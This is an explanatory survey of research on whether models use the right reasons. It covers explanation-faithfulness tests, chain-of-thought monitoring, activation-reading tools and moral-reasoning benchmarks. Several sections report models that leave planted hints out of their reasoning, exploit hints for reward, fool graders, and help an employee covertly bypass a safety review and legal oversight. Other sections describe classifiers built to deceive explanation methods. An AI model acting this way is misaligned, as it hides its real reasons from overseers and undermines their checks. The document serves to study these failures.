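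Without the random regions, this failure would have been very hard to notice, because HINT and SCR used human reasons, penalized models for ignoring them, and produced a large gain on a test where the shortcut fails. Crediting such a gain to the reasons therefore requires a control that uses meaningless reasons. The reversed scores make an especially good control, because random regions will sometimes include relevant ones by chance.

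### Replies from visual question answering

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that a method can pass this control. Besides training models to answer correctly, the researchers trained them to answer from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only unimportant ones, give unimportant regions no weight, and match human judgments of which regions matter.

On computer-generated scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly, the baseline model scored 36.8% on questions with changed answer frequencies. VisFIS scored 43.8%, but only 33.3% when it was given random regions. The random version is a fairly weak baseline, because it trains the model to answer with the important objects hidden. A fairer comparison is a model trained with random parts of the picture hidden and no human annotations, which scored 39.1%. VisFIS beat that model by 4.7 points, while HINT and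 SCR did not beat it. With a stronger model, VisFIS gained only about one point over ordinary training.

Oddly, VisFIS lowered the average agreement between the models' explanations and the human annotations. Ying and colleagues investigated this using 4 million predictions. When an explanation was faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time at the highest level of agreement and about 12.5% at the lowest. When the explanation was unfaithful, agreement had essentially no relation to accuracy, so averaging over both kinds hides how strongly the two are related for faithful explanations.

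They also measured how well models met the demands about important and unimportant regions, and tested whether this helped predict accuracy on the questions with changed answer frequencies. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on those questions. Adding the measures of right reasons gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to judge models by their reasons.

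*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) gives reason to think the test is at fault instead. It examines several such tests, including VQA-CP and a large one built like those in VisFIS. On the large test, the same baseline model answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers did not rest on the relevant objects. This would help explain why a model's reliance on those objects doesn't predict its accuracy.

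A stricter test kept the question but changed the object in the picture description that the model receives, for example from a cat to a dog. The baseline model's accuracy fell to 16.3%, and few of its remaining correct answers lacked proper grounding. Retraining it on descriptions that reliably included the relevant objects raised accuracy to 64.4%, without any penalty on explanations. Part of the original problem may have been that the descriptions were too unreliable to be worth using.

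### Replies from text classification

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 versions of explanation regularization for text, combining three kinds of explanation with six ways of measuring the mismatch with human rationales. They trained models on short film reviews. On reviews of the same kind, every version scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, about the same as ordinary training. On longer film reviews from another collection, ordinary training scored 89.8%, and the 18 versions ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%. Results for natural language inference varied similarly on new data.

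Most versions based on gradients or attention helped, and the worst results came from explanations produced by a separate trained model. Joshi and colleagues suspect this was because they had not trained that model to be faithful. Lists of positive and negative words often worked as well on new reviews as rationales marked by hand, which would make the method much cheaper. But all these gains are relative to a model trained without a penalty, and Shrestha and colleagues' experiment shows that this comparison can't establish that the content of the rationales caused the gains.

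*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that the usual penalties did not make text classifiers rely effectively on the words people consider important, and that greater reliance on those words did not predict better out-of-distribution results. Forcing the models to rely on them more made those results worse.

The hate speech studies of 2025 and 2026 have not settled the question, because Muscato and colleagues' control with random words gave different results in English and Portuguese.

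## Testing whether an explanation reports the real reason

Penalizing a model for bad explanations changes its reasons only if the explanations are faithful. Eilertsen and colleagues trained attention to match human annotations, but that attention apparently wasn't faithful. Most tests of faithfulness change the evidence that an explanation highlights and measure the effect on the output.

### Deleting the evidence

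*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets with human rationales and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Both use p, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the whole text.

- Comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)
- Sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 95% probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "I left after an hour". Removing those words lowers the probability to 40%, and this drop of 0.55 is the explanation's comprehensiveness. Keeping only those words lowers the probability from 95% to 90%, and this drop of 0.05 is its sufficiency. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

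Suppose the review also calls the film "the worst of the year". Deleting "I left after an hour" might then lower the probability only to 94%, because the other phrase is enough by itself. Comprehensiveness would be 0.01 even if the classifier had used both phrases. An explanation that highlights the whole review would score very well on both measures while explaining nothing, so comparisons have to use explanations that highlight the same amount of text.

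DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each text by importance, then either deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% or kept only those words, and averaged the results. They also scored how well each ranking agreed with the words people had marked. The table gives results for film reviews and for FEVER, a task in which a classifier checks claims against source texts.

| Words ranked by | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
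|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews, LIME's explanations matched people's hardly better than a random ranking did, but they were the most faithful by both measures. Attention matched people's explanations best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On FEVER, attention was about as faithful as a random ranking. LIME may have an unfair advantage on these measures because it works by altering the input and observing the output, which is close to what they reward.

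Critics of these measures usually object that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Without "delight", the review "This Pixar film is a delight" becomes "This Pixar film is a", an incomplete sentence. The classifier's confidence may drop because the sentence is broken, even if the classifier didn't rely on the missing word. The problem is worse for sufficiency, which can leave only a few unconnected words. The random ranking partly controls for this, since it breaks sentences too.

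Hooker and colleagues (2019) had trained a new image classifier after each round of deletion, so that incomplete inputs were no longer unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model, which takes less computation and still tests the model being explained. A retrained model can switch to other evidence, so its accuracy shows whether the deleted features carried information missing from the remaining ones, not whether the original model used them.

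DeYoung and colleagues count models that select their own rationale, like the one by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, as faithful by construction. That is true of the part that predicts the label, but the part that selects the words takes the whole text as input, and the selected words don't show why it selected them.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so it could only memorize the labels. A heatmap that looks the same after either change can't be explaining what the network learned.

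The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed because its crisp outlines of the object hardly changed when the later layers, which do the most to distinguish categories, had random weights. An edge detector draws similar pictures without using the network at all. People would probably have found the guided backpropagation heatmaps convincing, because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

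Passing the test shows only that the heatmap responds to the model's weights. It can still highlight the wrong evidence.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights may be an unreliable explanation of a network's prediction, though they are readily available because the network computes one for every word anyway. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

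Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the second result proves less than it seems to. Jain and Wallace had picked substitute weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no training process had produced a model that worked that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. When they transferred the attention weights to a simpler model, the original weights were more useful than the new ones. They also suggested first testing the classifier with all the weights fixed at the same value. On some datasets it did about as well as before, so attention could hardly have been explaining its predictions there.

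Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Two different sets of attention weights may each describe a way of reaching the answer, but someone checking whether a classifier relied on a shortcut needs to know which way it actually used. For that purpose, Jain and Wallace's doubts seem justified. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention misleads because a network has already mixed information between words by the time it computes the weights, so a high weight on "film" may reflect information from "terrible" next to it.

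### Explanations that hide the evidence

Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers that put almost no attention on forbidden words, such as those that reveal a person's gender, but still used them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that used race to judge real people. When it detected the artificial inputs that LIME depends on, it used a harmless feature, so LIME reported that feature instead of race.

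A developer who penalizes attention to forbidden words might unintentionally produce a model that still uses them, because low attention to the words satisfies the penalty whether or not the model uses them. An intervention test would be harder for such a model to pass. If a realistic change to a person's gender alters the prediction, the classifier uses gender, even if the explanation highlights something else.

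### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on a large family of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on a neutral baseline input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

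Two models with a single feature, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², show the difficulty. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1, so completeness forces the only feature's score to be 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether slightly increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

For rich enough classes of models, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering questions like this one, including whether a model relies on a shortcut. The result concerns only what a user can infer from the scores alone. It doesn't apply to simple models such as linear ones, where the score does reveal the slope. It also doesn't cover methods without the two properties, such as the plain gradient, which directly answers the question about small changes.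 A user can still set x to 1.1 and run the model, and the paper favors this sort of direct testing when the question is specific enough.

### Planted hints

A chain of thought looks like a rationale that a language model has written for itself. Deleting its words isn't much use if the question is whether it leaves something out. Turpin and colleagues (2023) therefore planted the reason themselves. In the usual version of the test, researchers

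1. ask the model a question and record its answer,
2. ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B",
3. keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer,
4. count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint's influence.

If a model changes its answer on 40 questions after seeing a hint and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, its score is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that point to a wrong answer, which makes it easier to attribute a change to the hint. It also avoids multiple choice, where a model can pick the hinted answer by chance.

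The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern marking the answer, and others were suspicious, such as grading code or information the model should not have had. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates at which models acknowledged these hints as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate a little before it leveled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain why models left out the hints.

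Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that included one. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency (35.5%), followed by those that relied on users' opinions (53.9%).

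These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' but depend heavily on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and that for users' opinions two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an acknowledgment. A model might write "the user mentions C" and then argue for C entirely on its merits. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) counts this as a mention and uses a separate label for reasoning that treats the suggestion as evidence or uses it to break a tie.

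Young used a keyword count and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognizing the hint's influence and suppressing mention of it in their answers to the user. But some of the gap may arise because chains of thought often repeat parts of the question, including the hint, and final answers seldom do. Still, someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in most cases.

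Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. So a model doesn't have a single rate of faithfulness, and a rate measured with planted hints may not hold for other explanations, such as its reasons for refusing a request.

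Models also give unfaithful reasoning when there is no planted cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### When the model needs to write

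The planted-hint results are weak evidence about harder tasks, because a model can follow "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" without writing anything down. If the hint were an encrypted message, the model might have to decode it step by step, and the decoding would appear in the chain of thought. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues made this argument for the evaluator METR in the 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Young credits a related argument to Baker and colleagues, who think a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the computation. For example, a monitor needs to notice only one of the many steps in a plan to break into a server.

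*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's written reasoning influenced its answer more when the problem took more computation and when the model had been trained specifically to reason. In larger models without that training, the answer often did not depend on the written reasoning.

The reply applies only to tasks that a model can't do without putting its reasoning into words, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* disputes it even for those. The number of such tasks may also be falling. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026),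 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### CHIVE

Planted hints have another weakness, which is that researchers already know the cause they are looking for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for the causes of behavior nobody planted. It works in four steps:

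1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then writes a yes/no question that defines the behavior.
3. Investigate. An Opus agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the system collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes/no question about every one of them.
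4. Verify. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while neutral names did not. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

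This is Clever Hans behavior in a language model, and renaming the parameters resembles Pfungst's use of blinders. Renaming also avoids the problem with deletion, because code with parameters called "a" and "b" is ordinary. Other discoveries were more closely related to safety. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review and legal oversight, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" in the model's instructions.

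Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. The false claims are fairly plausible, since the agent had thought each of those causes worth testing.

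They also removed claims with vague causes, claims whose effect did not recur when an agent repeated the edit, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining cases are cleaner than model behavior in general, but the main result was the same without the filters.

### Reading the activations

The researchers used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text. A predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main test) sees the conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 for guessing). Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

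- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it, and rewarded them for an accurate reconstruction.
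- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The predictor had read-only tools, because if it could change the prompt or the activations, it could run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
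| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls, more positions in the text and better prompts, and used another model overnight to look for improvements to the setup. None of this helped, so poor use of the tools probably isn't the whole explanation.

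The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The autoencoder's descriptions changed Opus's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case the descriptions helped. Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from programs that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

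In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. When asked about streamers' goals, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting ended the behavior. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own. Its estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

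This second case seems typical of the difficulty. The tool outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but the conversation given to the predictor usually contained both already. The missing information was whether the feature caused the behavior. Among 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions stated this causal link for only 3. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation alone raised the score by only 0.001.

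The same tools had done well in earlier tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural-language autoencoder beat agents without one at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues think such tests are easier because narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for instance, that word may show up in its activations even when nobody has mentioned it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt and doesn't stand out from the rest of it.

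### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior, then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not included. In one test, a user described a quarrel and added an opinion about who was to blame. The model was then asked whether removing the opinion would change its verdict. Before this training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never answered yes before training, and afterward it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

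To test whether this ability came from a model's insight into its own workings, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behavior. The training therefore seems to have taught each model to predict a particular model's behavior from examples rather than through insight into itself. Training on whole written explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong, so they misled strong models, although they helped weak ones predict the effects of edits.

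*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later used CHIVE to produce training data from another Qwen model, with more than 5,000 edits whose effects the researchers measured.

### Why the tools may still be useful

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for not abandoning the tools. Anyone who can run the model can check a claim about a prompt edit directly, so developers use the tools for questions they can't check that way, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it. The behavior in those cases, such as writing code to fool a grader, is often more elaborate than a coding slip and may leave clearer traces in the activations. Developers also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew that it was concealing something, and this is worth knowing even if the belief had no effect.

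They also acknowledge that this defense is limited, because a finding that a model viewed a forbidden action as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. That is a causal claim, so they recommend treating it as "suggestive evidence" until someone changes the prompt or the activations and observes the result. They also suggest that developers report what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone, which most published case studies leave out.

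The researchers tested another common defense of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of, on four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause the tool had found was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are few, but they suggest that thinking of the right explanation is often easier than telling it from the wrong ones.

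Anthropic is nevertheless using such tools more. Lindsey writes that his team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks toward safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved feasible, and tools that do it are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its production models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

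This is compatible with the CHIVE results, because monitoring is easier than explaining. If a description of the activations mentions concealment, a person can look at what the model did, and a false alarm takes only some of that person's time. But to tell whether a model refused to help with a poisoning because someone would be hurt, we need the causal link that the tools almost never supplied.

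## What counts as a right reason for safe behavior

A fully faithful explanation of a refusal doesn't establish whether the reason was a good one. For a picture classifier, an expert could usually judge this by looking, as the plant scientist did with the sugar beet leaves, and a mask over the pixels could record the judgment. But the reason to decline a request may be a likely consequence, a person's intent, a rule or a duty, none of which has to correspond to a particular passage in the text.

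### One request, six reasons

Suppose a care home worker asks a language model, "One of my residents keeps refusing her sleeping pills. How can I hide them in her food?" The home allows staff to hide medicine only if a doctor has approved it, and the model declines to help.

The table lists six reasons the model might have relied on and shows whether three common views would accept each one. On a harm-based view, a good reason has to concern harm the answer would probably cause. On a rule-based view, a valid rule or right has to forbid the act. On a role-based view, the reason has to follow from the position of whoever is asked, here an assistant that advises strangers and is not the resident's doctor.

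| Reason for declining | Harm-based view | Rule-based view | Role-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pills could make her fall | Yes | Only if a rule covers this danger | Only if protecting her is part of the role |
| The worker may just want a quiet night | Only as a sign of likely harm | Only if a rule concerns motives | Yes, if a careful adviser would ask about it |
| No doctor has approved it | Only as a sign of likely harm | Yes | Yes, because the decision belongs to the doctor |
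| She has a right to refuse | Only if overriding her would harm her | Yes | Only if the role includes duties to her |
| An assistant should not make medical decisions | Only if its advice would probably be bad | Only if its developer has such a rule | Yes |
| The request contains "hide" and "in her food" | No | No | No |

A mask helps only with the last row. The request doesn't mention the danger of a fall, and an annotator can't mark an approval that isn't there. The word "refusing" does appear, but it could refer to her right to refuse or to a bad reaction to the pills, so marking it wouldn't specify which reason the model should use.

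Researchers could still separate the reasons by changing the facts. If the worker adds that a doctor has approved hiding the pills, lack of approval is no longer a reason not to help. If the pills are vitamins, there is no danger of a fall, but her right to refuse them remains. A model that starts helping after the first change but not the second was probably relying on the missing approval.

If a model has several sufficient reasons to refuse a request, removing one may not change its refusal, just as deleting one phrase from a film review may not change how a model classifies it. People with different views will also disagree about which changes should have made the model help.

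### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in Nature for testing whether language models respond to moral reasons. Their main distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to the news site of a university where one of them teaches (UAB Reporter, 2026).

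Two models that decline the care worker's request perform equally well, whatever their reasons. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Ross and colleagues similarly hoped that their classifiers would generalize well if they were right for the right reasons.

The first of three challenges that Haas and colleagues describe is that it is difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data, which includes the moral questions experts have devised for people and commentary on the answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that a model can imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues therefore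 want new questions designed to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply.

The second challenge is that moral considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie keeps a surprise party secret.

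UAB Reporter describes the third challenge, pluralism, as the variation of moral norms between cultures and fields, which may require culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* instead describes it as a property of the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than a stable one. Both are real difficulties, and the second makes the first worse, since a model that can adopt any perspective can agree with whoever is testing it.

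The main proposal is to write test questions with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not. If a question asks whether a lie is wrong, adding that the lie keeps a surprise party secret should change the model's answer, but moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Researchers need both kinds of change because a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only irrelevant changes, and a model that reacts to every change would pass a test with only relevant ones.

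### Finding what matters in a messy case

Most tests of moral reasoning don't require models to find the relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies and found only one that made models pick these facts out of raw information. Nearly all the others used scenarios in which most of the relevant facts had already been picked out.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on this step. Both read short cases, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information they wanted. Almost 600 online assessors per experiment then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

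The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any task, and four of the six did significantly better at finding the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new cases, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features, and none did significantly better.

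The researchers gave each model a skill score β, with ordinary people at zero. According to their statistical model, the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to a person's is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For finding relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so its chance of being preferred fell from 53% to 41%. The other two weaker models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, had chances of 45% and 47%.

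These gaps are modest, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the researchers used each model's first answer but picked the best of several human answers to each case. The new cases also differed from the old ones in ways other than the added details. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on the new cases, which suggests either that the task needs no expertise or that the assessors couldn't recognize expertise.

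In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) changed only the irrelevant part of the prompt. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and put one before each moral question. Many of the questions had a clearly better answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them.

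Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the better action. The effect was largest on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, whose probability of choosing the better action fell by more than 30 percentage points on the clear questions. But every kind of story lowered Llama's score, including the neutral ones. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by somewhat over 10 points at most, so much of Llama's drop probably came from the extra text rather than the stories' mood.

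The images had much weaker effects. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, also shifted on the clear questions, but the changes were not significant on the two datasets that asked it to judge other people's behavior. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, but letting them reason first reduced the effect.

The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3 4B, suggests a partial explanation. The model treated a bad experience with a roommate as a clue to what a person in that mood would probably do, which is a sensible way to predict behavior but a poor way to decide how to behave. Shaw and colleagues also admit that people can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant.

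Newer models look much better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 generated cases. They asked each model to list the relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They measured how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

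The models' feature lists had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, depending on the model. The added text often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A tiny model used as a check did far worse, with several scores near or below the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

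This is good evidence that current models are hard to distract when asked for the relevant features, but weaker evidence of moral competence. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The test also measures only the list, whereas Shaw and colleagues measured a choice, and a model could list the same features each time and still choose differently.

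### Expert rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, is the most detailed attempt to write down good moral reasons. Some of the dilemmas come from people seeking advice. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 for a critical mistake to +3 for a critically important point. A language model then judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

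The models' chains of thought satisfied between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They did much worse on the criteria for explaining how conflicting considerations fit together, with scores from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for a large Qwen3 model. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini missed that students who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. The chain-of-thought scores had almost no correlation with results on mathematics and coding tests.

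That looks like good performance with limited competence. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the low scores came mostly from how the test was set up. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had written an analysis, which normally leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists too. The table compares the two results on 100 dilemmas.

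| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the experts' rubric that its rubric captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The models' rubrics also included points missing from the experts'. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the experts, comparisons with 11 models found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the expert's. Many of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models' and experts' rubrics had similar numbers of unique points about consequences (878 and 917) and role obligations (173 and 176), and the models' had more about duties and rights (397 and 237). By this count, the models' rubrics cover all three views in the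 care-home table about as well as the experts' do.

Zhu and Lazar checked the experts' criteria against *MoReBench*'s instruction that a criterion should fit most good answers rather than one particular line of argument. Two language models rewrote the 44% that failed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a strong reply to the claim that models don't know which considerations matter. Some of the original criteria were also unfair by the benchmark's own standard. *MoReBench* contains further evidence that its scores look worse than they are. Even good expert-written analyses of about 500 words averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 under the same scoring rule. The comparison is rough because longer texts tend to meet more criteria, but a model that scores 70 isn't obviously a poor reasoner.

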